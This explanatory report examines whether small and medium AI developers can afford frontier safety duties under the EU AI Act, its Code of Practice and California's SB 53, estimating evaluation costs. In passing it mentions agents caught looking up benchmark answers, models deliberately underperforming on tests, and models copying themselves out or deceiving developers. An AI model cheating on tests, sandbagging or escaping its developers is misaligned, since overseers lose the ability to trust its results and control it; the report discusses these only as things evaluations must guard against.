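# Can small and medium-sized AI developers meet safety and evaluation standards written for frontier labs?

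## What frontier developers are asked to do, and who counts as a small developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and that other companies build products on it. A model with that range of abilities could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Since 2023, developers and governments have therefore worked out safety practices to find such dangerous abilities before a model is released.

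Some of these practices are still promises, which sixteen companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey from a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts four more companies that have joined since. Other practices are now law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the most capable models offered in Europe, California has SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

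The people who wrote these rules mostly had companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in mind, which have thousands of staff and billions of dollars. But a company of sixty people can also train a powerful model. To judge whether it can meet the same standards, we have to ask whether the rules cover it, whether it is able to comply, and whether it chooses to. If a developer publishes no safety tests, outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt, unable to comply, or unwilling to.

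### The five duties

Five duties recur across the laws, codes and pledges. The broadest is to have a safety framework, a company-wide document that sets out which risks the developer tests for, which results would trigger action, and what that action is. Most frameworks use capability thresholds. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's framework once it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A model at that level needs safeguards before release. METR found twelve published frameworks by December 2025. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them for breaking their own commitments.

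A framework is of little use without dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model has reached a threshold. These evaluations most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some developers also test whether a model could copy itself across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive its developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the EU's list as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

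External evaluation is needed because developers have an interest in good results. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers one voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its signatories commit to bringing in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. California's rule is looser. A large developer must describe in its framework how it engages with third parties, and then do what it described.

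The fourth duty is to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has a copy of the model and can remove its safeguards. The EU code requires developers to defend the weights against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. Insiders include the model itself, if it tries to copy itself out. For an open-weight model, this duty loses most of its purpose at release, because anyone can then download the weights.

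Developers also have to report serious incidents to a public authority within a fixed time. The EU code gives them between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. California gives them fifteen days, or 24 hours where people are in imminent danger. Keeping somebody on duty who would notice an incident takes more work than writing the report.

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it apply whether or not a company signs. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has to show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

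### What an evaluation involves

In the simplest evaluations, testers ask the model hundreds of questions, about virology for example, and compare its score with that of human experts. Harder evaluations test the danger more directly. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the difference in their results measures the model's contribution. In an agent benchmark, the model itself uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, such as breaking into a practice network. Developers combine these methods. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, for biological risk by running uplift trials with novices, measuring how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, an openly available set of biology questions.

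Most of the labour in testing goes into elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. A high score shows that the model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that it lacked a good prompt or the right tool, or that its training led it to refuse. Testers therefore have to try many prompts, build software around the model, allow it repeated attempts and, where they can, use a version that does not refuse. If they stop early, they may miss an ability that someone else finds after release.

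According to Kodama and Chen, the EU code recommends giving evaluators access to the model's internal workings and to minimally guarded versions, documentation, enough computing power, staff and engineering help, and at least twenty business days before release. Among twelve companies that publish frameworks, METR found that seven commit to proper elicitation. The other five include Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and the chip maker NVIDIA, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation.

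### Three measures of size

"Small" has no single meaning in these rules because lawmakers measure three different things. EU law generally sorts companies by headcount combined with turnover or balance sheet. California separates "large" frontier developers from the rest by yearly revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. Both also use training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model.

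Staff and revenue describe the company, while compute describes the model and is a rough proxy for what it can do. A legislator worried about burden has reason to look at staff and revenue, but one worried about bioweapons has reason to look at compute, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it.

The EU's ceilings for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) come from the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003). Those for small mid-caps (SMCs), the next class up, come from the Commission's *Definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025).

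| Size class | Staff | Yearly turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (SME) | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small (SME) | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized (SME) | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap (SMC) | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

A company has to stay under the staff ceiling but only one of the two financial ceilings. This matters a great deal for AI companies because investors' money adds to the balance sheet but not to turnover. A start-up with 60 staff, $5 million of turnover and a billion dollars of investors' money in the bank still counts as an SME. It is far over the balance-sheet ceiling but far under the turnover ceiling. It can spend most of that billion on computing without losing the status, since neither recommendation counts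 spending.

Whether a developer counts as an SME can depend on who invests in it. Once another company holds 25% or more of its capital or votes, a matching share of that company's staff and finances counts towards the developer's totals. If a chip maker with 30,000 employees buys 30% of the start-up, 9,000 people are added to the start-up's headcount and it no longer qualifies as an SME. Venture capital firms can hold 25% or more without this effect, provided they do not control the company.

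In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, wrote both definitions into the AI Act. The Act still refers to the 2025 SMC ceilings, but other EU laws are already moving to different ones. In November 2026 the Parliament voted for higher ceilings (fewer than 1,000 staff and either €200 million of turnover or a €172 million balance sheet) in areas such as data protection and batteries. The Council had not yet formally approved them when the Czech news site První zprávy reported the vote in *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026).

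### Four positions a small company can be in

Most small companies are below every threshold that would trigger the five duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose once its training takes more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly what a model with a billion parameters needs. Its developer must then provide documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but these requirements don't include testing for bioweapons. Open-source developers can skip part of the documentation.

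The code has three chapters, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the one on safety and security as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Small firms such as Pleias and Lawise have signed the code alongside Google and Microsoft, but their signatures are not evidence that they must meet that chapter's heavy requirements.

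The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on the scale of the whole European market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, manage its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. These obligations apply even if the developer has a small staff or releases the model under an open-source licence.

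A developer can challenge the presumption in its notification by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold by designating it. Small companies do cross the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu cites a February 2025 count of only 15 models above it, including Mistral Large 2, from a French developer much smaller than its American rivals.

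Many more companies modify another developer's model, for instance by training it further on legal texts. They take on a developer's obligations only if they change the model significantly. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, though CMS's *General-purpose AI models* stresses that this threshold is only indicative. For an original that took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Even a company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes and new training data.

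Finally, a company may sell a high-risk application, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides on credit. Its duties then depend on what the product is for, regardless of training compute, and are mostly technical documentation, quality management and conformity checks. The Digital Omnibus gives SMEs and SMCs real relief here by letting them use a simplified documentation form and scale their quality management to their size, though the European Parliament and Council still require the same "degree of rigour". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that many high-risk deadlines have also moved to 2027 and 2028.

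Complaints that the AI Act burdens small businesses often concern these applications. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the industry group ACT, argues that high-risk obligations are disproportionate for small companies. That may well be right, but it isn't evidence about the cost of testing a frontier model.

### An example company and the fixed-cost argument

A hypothetical company has 60 staff, yearly spending of $60 million, turnover of $5 million, and one open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Because it has more than 50 employees, it is a medium-sized enterprise, and so an SME. Its model is still above the EU's compute threshold, so the AI Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. In California the company is not a frontier developer, because SB 53's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, almost seven times the compute it used.

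The usual argument that such a company cannot carry frontier duties is about fixed costs, and it fits into a formula. Let F be the yearly cost of compliance that exists whatever the company's size, such as keeping up a framework, securing the weights and having a person on call for incidents. Let v be the cost of evaluating one model, n the number of models it releases in a year, and S its yearly spending. Then

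burden = (F + vn) / S

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $2 million. That is 3.3% of the example company's $60 million in spending, and 0.02% of the spending of a developer that spends $10 billion. Spending is a fairer measure than turnover because a company that lives on investors' money does not pay its bills out of turnover. Measured against turnover, the small company's share would be 40%.

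Per-model costs also weigh more heavily on the small company. If one evaluation costs $500,000 (also an invented figure), the small company pays 0.8% of its spending for its single model, while the large developer pays 0.05% for ten models. To spend the same share, the large developer would have to release about 167 models a year.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that F does not shrink for a small firm and that the duty applies to the firm at all. The first assumption is partly plausible, because a biology test needs the same experts whoever trained the model. Other parts of F may be lower for a small firm, since a newcomer can borrow from the frameworks that larger companies have published, and a regulator can accept simpler procedures from a very small company. The second assumption depends on training compute. In Europe, the example company would normally have none of the five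 duties with a training run of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but would by default have all of them at 1.1 × 10^25.

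## What it costs to evaluate one model properly

The $500,000 evaluation cost in the fixed-cost example was invented, but several research teams have published what their evaluations cost, which allows a better estimate. Most of the published figures cover only computing, which costs less than paying people to get the best performance out of the model or running studies with human participants. A company that spends $60 million a year can easily afford the computing for the usual benchmarks.

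### What it costs to run the benchmarks

The most detailed cost figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by researchers at Princeton. The team tested 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks. The tasks included fixing bugs in real software, using shopping websites, reproducing the results of scientific papers and handling requests to an airline. The team made 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, for about $40,000.

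A language model only produces text, so to do such tasks it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, carries out its commands and feeds back the results. Kapoor and colleagues therefore tested combinations of model and scaffold. They spread the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours, and recorded the cost of every call to a model. They also had a language model search the logs for cheating and malfunctions, and found eight cases in which an agent had looked up a benchmark's answers online. Their software is free to use, which helps small developers because setting up a single benchmark could previously take someone a week.

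The average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 on a set of data-analysis tasks to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark where agents use live websites. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as all the other evaluations combined. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while GPT-5 with another scaffold cost $171 and got 42%.

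In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for longer reasoning did not make a model more accurate. But those models date from 2025, so the result isn't a good reason for a safety tester to save money on reasoning with newer ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, on its *GPT-6 Astra* page, gives it a score of 43 at the lowest effort setting and 57 at the highest. The model wrote five times as much text at the highest setting as at the lowest.

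A better scaffold can matter even more. On its live leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL* team reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better at reproducing scientific papers once they replaced the original scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code. After correcting some grading errors by hand, they put its score at 95.5% and declared the benchmark solved. That evaluation cost $87. A developer who used only the original scaffold would have badly underestimated the model, and a larger computing budget would not have fixed the mistake.

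*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a harder and more expensive test, asked agents to reproduce the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. A 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400, or $8,000 for all 20. Another model graded the attempts against 8,316 criteria, which added $66 per paper.

In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, which studies AI evaluation, collected evaluation prices from across the field. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one full PaperBench evaluation at about $9,500. A lighter version, which grades the code without running it, costs about $4,200. Starace and colleagues found that the lighter version's scores correlate only weakly with those of the full test.

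### Why some benchmarks shrink and others don't

A developer can save money by running only part of a benchmark, which works very well for question-and-answer tests. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, a suite of 65,000 questions that could cost over $10,000 to run on one model. They cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order.

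The reason is statistical. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the n questions are independent, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets half the questions right, the error in its score is 0.2 percentage points with 65,000 questions and 2 points with 650. Two models ten points apart will almost always keep their order with 650 questions. Models close together in the ranking may swap places, but Perlitz and colleagues found that they often do so even with all the questions.

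Agent benchmarks have much less room for cuts. Several on the Princeton leaderboard have about 50 tasks, so the error is already 7 points, and halving the number of tasks raises it to 10. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore selects tasks by difficulty. A task that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails does little to tell agents apart. The information a task gives about agents' ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the chance that an agent passes, and is highest when p is one half.

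Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed, which removed 44–70% of the tasks. The Hugging Face article describes this as a 2- to 3.5-fold saving. Even when the agents used unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection method ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly.

The short test was less reliable at predicting the scores themselves. With unfamiliar scaffolds, the share of the variation in full scores that it could predict fell from 90% to 65%. This matters more for a safety framework than for a leaderboard, which needs only the order, because whether a model has crossed a safety threshold depends on its actual score. Ndzomga's filter would also remove the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability would probably show up first. So a developer can use the short version for cheap checks during training, but should run the full test before release.

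Benchmarks that require training models can hardly be made smaller. To judge one new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, researchers have to train 80 models for 12 hours each. According to Hugging Face, that takes 960 hours on an H100 chip and costs about $2,400. Leaving out a dataset would save money but leave the design untested on that subject.

### The example company's benchmark bill

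The $40,000 covers nine models, so the average is about $4,400 per model, which pays for several scaffolds and effort settings. Ndzomga estimates that running a single agent through the Princeton benchmarks in the study costs a median of roughly $800 in fees. Adding up the most expensive run listed for each benchmark gives about $7,600, so $4,400 is a reasonable middle figure.

One run per task isn't enough. Kapoor and colleagues mostly made single runs because they couldn't afford more, so they couldn't calculate error margins. Hugging Face budgets for eight repeats, and cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent scored 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed on all eight.

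Safety testers also need to repeat each test, because an attacker may need only one success, whereas an airline wants an agent that succeeds every time. A model with a 25% chance of completing an attack has a 90% chance of completing it at least once in eight independent attempts.

With eight repeats, the nine agent benchmarks cost about $36,000 and PaperBench costs $76,000. The total is about $112,000, or about 0.2% of the example company's yearly spending. A company that can pay for a training run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP can't plausibly say these evaluations are too expensive.

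### Testing for danger

However, these benchmarks measure general capability, which is only a proxy for danger. None of the nine agent benchmarks involves weapons, and Kapoor and colleagues left cybersecurity for later work. PaperBench comes closest to measuring a danger, because OpenAI offers it as a measure of how well AI can do AI research by itself, which several safety frameworks track. A developer that ran only these tests would learn a lot about how useful its model is but very little about whether the model could help someone make a virus.

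Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks costs about as much in computing as running an ordinary agent benchmark. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models of 2026, ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) each. The model completed the whole attack in three of the ten attempts. At that success rate, a tester who tried only once would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability.

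The technology blogger Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, citing AISI's paper, that the best attempt by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about $80 and took ten hours. Ten attempts at that price would cost $800, or about $4,000 for Mythos, which costs five times as much per token. These figures exclude the work of building the network. A model that fails within that budget might still succeed with a larger one, since AISI expects models to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

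Biology is harder to test. Question sets cost little to run but are expensive to write. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. These question sets have also lost much of their value for ruling out danger. Developers could cite low scores as evidence of safety while models did worse than experts, but by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

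A high score doesn't prove the opposite, because somebody with good instructions may still fail in the laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to test this. Half had only the internet, and half also had the best models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

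Of the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group got further on many intermediate steps, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, nobody could have predicted these results from the benchmark scores.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes continuing to use benchmarks for each release and running a large trial about twice a year. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer can tighten the safeguards of a model already in use.

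METR accepts this only for releases that the developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes open-weight models like the example company's. By METR's reasoning, that company may have the strongest reason to wait for a trial's results, although it has the least money to run one.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a lighter study. Ten people without a scientific background answered biology questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific training and programming experience typically did one longer coding task each. The study is much easier to organise because everything took place on computers, but it can't detect the practical difficulties people face in a laboratory.

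### A budget for the example company

The rest of the budget depends on assumptions. Suppose the company employs four testing specialists (one in biology, one in cybersecurity, and two engineers who work on elicitation) at $300,000 each, including overheads. Suppose also that the engineers use twice as much computing to try out prompts and scaffolds as the final benchmark runs take.

The company also needs to compare the model's scores with those of human experts. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three attempts to replicate each of four papers. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41% after 48 hours, and o1 got 27%. If the company needs three such groups (for AI research, biology and cybersecurity), and each group makes 12 attempts of 40 hours at $100 an hour, it pays $144,000.

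Finally, a computer-based biology study might cost $150,000, half to pay participants for 1,500 hours at $50 an hour and half to organise it.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks and PaperBench, eight repeats | $112,000 | Kapoor and colleagues; Hugging Face |
| Ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack | $4,000 | Bowley, at the price of Mythos |
| Computing for elicitation | $224,000 | Assumption |
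| Four specialists for a year | $1,200,000 | Assumption |
| Expert comparison groups | $144,000 | Assumption |
| Computer-based biology study | $150,000 | Assumption |
| Total | $1,834,000 | |

The total is about 3.1% of the company's yearly spending. Staff account for two thirds of the total and the benchmark runs for 6%. If the company replaces the computer-based study with a $1.9 million laboratory trial, the total rises to about $3.6 million, or 6% of yearly spending, and the trial becomes the largest item.

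Salaries are the weakest assumption in the budget. The version without a laboratory trial costs $1.4 million at $200,000 per specialist and $2.6 million at $500,000, though staff remain the largest item in both cases. The company can save on the comparison groups by using tests that already have published human results. The budget leaves out the fees of external evaluators, which the company would have to add.

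The specialists' pay is a fixed cost, because the company needs them whether it releases one model or three. The other items cost $634,000 per model, so the invented figure of $500,000 was a little low.

Three per cent of the budget is a real burden for a start-up with 60 employees, roughly equal to two employees' share, but it is hard to call it prohibitive.

 

METR considers finding skilled people, especially to organise the studies, a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than cost. The trial by Hong and colleagues took as many people as the example company has in its whole testing team, so that team would have had little time for anything else.

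A developer that spends $10 billion a year could pay for the $3.6 million version with 0.04% of its budget. Its models also get tests that no developer has to build, such as AISI's simulated network. Whether such institutes also have time for small developers is a separate problem. Large labs also share some costs through their joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum is funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics.

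Sharing would help small developers even more. If ten of them split a $1.9 million trial, each would pay $190,000, not much more than the computer-based study costs in the table. But participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could switch freely between models from three companies. A trial like that measures what AI in general adds, so it can't show that one particular model is safe.

### What pushes the bill up or down

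The example company would probably pay less for computing than the table suggests, because its model is likely to be cheaper to run than the leading ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis paid an average of $7.63 per task to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and $0.25 to test GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 53 for Fable.

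A developer that tests its own model also doesn't pay another company's profit margin. Suppose the example company's model has 125 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, which gives the example's 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and running the model takes roughly two. Kapoor and colleagues' whole project used about 2.5 billion tokens across nine models, so the company could process the same amount of text with about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.004% of its training compute. Chips are less efficient at running a model than at training one, but even a tenfold loss would only raise the share to 0.04%.

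Prices for a given level of ability are falling fast too. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that models close to the frontier had become two to three times cheaper per task within eight days.

Harder tests, however, raise the cost. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis put the cost of testing Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task. The same model cost twice as much on the later version of the index, which has harder tasks. A complete run cost $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, according to The Decoder. The index changed in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a tester who wants to keep up has to pay for the newer tests.

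Longer tasks also need more human work. METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, and most of its original tasks took eight hours or less. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest of them, and METR could only place its ability somewhere between 5 and 66 hours. METR concluded that it must build much longer tasks, and getting a human comparison for each one means paying experts to spend days on it. AISI has the same problem, with only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human results for them.

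A small developer near the frontier can avoid some of this cost. If its model clearly fails tasks that take a person two hours, the developer doesn't need to test it on tasks that take a week. This saving shrinks as the model improves.

Evaluating several models a year costs less per model than evaluating one. If the example company released four models a year, and the same four specialists could test them all, it would pay for the expert comparison groups once and for the other per-model items four times. The total would be about $3.3 million, or 5.5% of its spending. A laboratory trial before every release would raise the total to about $10.3 million, or 17% of its spending, and the laboratory sessions alone would take 32 weeks of the year.

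## The EU code of practice applied to a 60-person developer

That budget pays for the tests a careful company might choose for itself. A company whose model falls under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules has less choice, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out many of the steps. Its Safety and Security chapter, from July 2025, groups the duties into ten commitments and adds detail in four appendices. Suppose the example company signs the code and wants to release its open-weight model in Europe.

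### Notifying the Commission

The company has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the compute threshold or when the company learns that it will. In practice the company learns this first, when it plans the run. If it spreads its 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP evenly over 90 days, the model doesn't pass the threshold until day 60.

By late 2026, the company has a strong argument against the presumption that its model carries systemic risk. Models from 2024 had already passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the best models have become far more capable since, so a new model slightly above the threshold is probably well behind them. The company could support its case with ordinary benchmark scores.

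A company that did nothing while waiting for the answer would be taking a risk. If the European Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so the company would already be in breach.

A higher threshold would spare the company all this, and the Commission has to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. But *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission's press release listing the Digital Omnibus changes, doesn't mention a higher threshold. It mentions only delays for high-risk systems and new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

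### The safety framework

The company must complete its safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. That leaves it at most six weeks from the day it knows the model will pass the threshold. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

For each of the main risks, the framework has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. The company also has to forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. For this it may use published surveys or estimates made jointly with other developers. During training, it runs lightweight automated tests at points it sets in advance, and these don't have to meet the standards for the full evaluation.

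Six weeks is little time for a company that has never written such a document. But most of the work is writing and deciding, and the company can start from the frameworks that larger developers have published.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. The review includes a list of every time the company failed to follow its own rules, with the reasons.

### The risks and the full assessment

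The company cannot leave out a risk even if it lacks the staff to test for it. The chapter requires it to assess all four risks on the EU's list, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, such as major accidents or threats to fundamental rights.

The budget worked out earlier would therefore be too small. It pays for specialists in biology and cybersecurity, but not in manipulation or nuclear weapons. One more specialist at the same assumed salary of $300,000 would cost another 0.5% of the company's yearly spending.

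Before release, the company fully assesses each risk. It works out how the model could cause the harm, gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes such as a test that missed one of the model's abilities. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or keep the model off the market.

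Much of this work has to be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. Since most of those developers are large, their methods help set the standard for the small company, and the standard rises as those methods improve.

The chapter also lets a company use less advanced methods if they are enough to rule out a risk conclusively, which could help a small developer a great deal. For example, a model that fails even the easy steps of a cyberattack, however hard the testers try, may not need the most elaborate cyber tests. The exception depends on the model being weak, so a small company with a very capable model can't use it.

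For an open-weight developer, the safeguards may be a bigger problem than the cost of testing. They have to withstand attacks, including retraining, and the company has to account for how it releases the model. Training a model to refuse questions about viruses gives little protection once anyone can download the weights and train the refusal away. If the model reaches a dangerous tier, the company has the same options as a larger developer. It could remove dangerous material from the training data and train again, or it could withhold the weights.

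### What the tests must look like

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires the company's full evaluations to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could. With an open-weight model, this means testing what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals. The company must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately does badly in a test.

Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results, which should also hold outside the test setting. Samwald and colleagues suggest large samples, repeated runs under varied conditions and a close reading of what the model wrote. A single run per task would hardly meet this standard.

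The people who run the tests need both technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for. As a guide, someone is suitable if they have a doctorate or similar research or engineering experience, have designed a widely used test, or have worked in the field for three years. The example company's four specialists could meet this standard for biology and cybersecurity.

Testing the four compulsory risks for the recommended 20 business days each takes four weeks if the team can test them all at the same time, or sixteen weeks if it is too small for that and tests them one after another. The computing budget also has to allow for repeat runs.

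A large laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues isn't compulsory. The chapter mentions studies with human participants as one possible method, alongside question sets and simulations. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that developers have considerable discretion in how they test for biological risks and report the results. For now, this lets a small company choose methods it can afford. It also makes results hard to compare between developers, which is why GovAI wants more consistent assessments. Common methods might even suit small developers, who would have less to design themselves.

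### External evaluators

The company must also bring in independent external evaluators for each risk, unless its model is "similarly safe or safer" or it searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. It could search, for example, by keeping a public call open for 20 business days.

If the company cannot find an external evaluator, it may carry on, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It also has to explain in its model report why it had none. A small company should publish its call for evaluators while the model is still training, because the call and the evaluation together could take eight weeks after the model is ready if it waits until then.

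It is unclear whether a company is excused if it finds a qualified evaluator but can't afford the fee. The chapter's exception covers a company that "fails to appoint" one, with no mention of price. The example company could argue that it failed to appoint an evaluator because it couldn't afford one. But signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of the code's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so it would be wrong to treat the exception as a general way to save money on evaluation.

 

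The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what should count as qualified and independent, so these criteria may become clearer.

After release, the company has to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards if one exists. An open-weight developer can do most of this by publishing the weights. The rest of its monitoring is harder, because it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. The chapter suggests watching public forums, software repositories and known malware, and collecting reports from users.

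### When the security duty falls away

The security commitment looks expensive for 60 people. The developer must at least be able to stop outside attackers comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The measures include encrypting the weights, checking the backgrounds of staff with access to them, isolating the model so that it can't copy itself out, and having a security team respond to alarms.

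A company can replace many of the listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose, and it can phase them in as the model becomes more capable, but it still has to reach the same level of protection. This flexibility should help a small company with simple systems and few people who need access.

Many small developers won't need to meet the code's security commitment, because it exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A model that only equals the best downloadable one still needs protection.

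The chapter doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths. If the company's model is worse than an open-weight rival at programming but better at virology, someone who stole it would gain a new ability, so the company would be unwise to claim the exemption. The claim is much stronger if the company's model is clearly worse at everything relevant to the four risks.

The commitment also ends once the developer publishes the weights, so the example company has to protect them only until release, if at all.

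### The model report and the concessions to small firms

Before release, the company writes a model report for the AI Office. In it, the company has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and say what would make that justification fail. The report must include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any reports from external evaluators. The company also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

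The AI Office should have the report by the day of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The company has to update the report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless that model hasn't changed. It also has to update the report if, for example, a similar model causes a serious incident.

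Developers have to publish summaries of the framework and the report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see very little of either. A small developer with nothing on its website may still have sent the AI Office a complete report.

The chapter makes these concessions to SMEs and SMCs:

| Subject | General rule | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance in general (recital h) | All commitments apply | Simplified compliance "should be possible"; exemptions from some reporting are possible |
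| Model report | Full detail | Less detail, as far as size and capacity make this necessary |
| Oversight of risk management | A board committee or independent body | Mainly one board member |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't also run research or products | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance that the system works | A responsible person, with internal audit or an equivalent | Periodic review by the board |
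| Outside access after release | Free access for enough independent evaluators | The company may ask the AI Office for help |
| External evaluation before release | Qualified evaluators, with two exceptions | The company may ask the AI Office for help |

Recital (h) says that small firms may be exempt from some reporting, but none of the chapter's numbered measures contains such an exemption. The example company still has to write a model report and report incidents by the same deadlines as Google.

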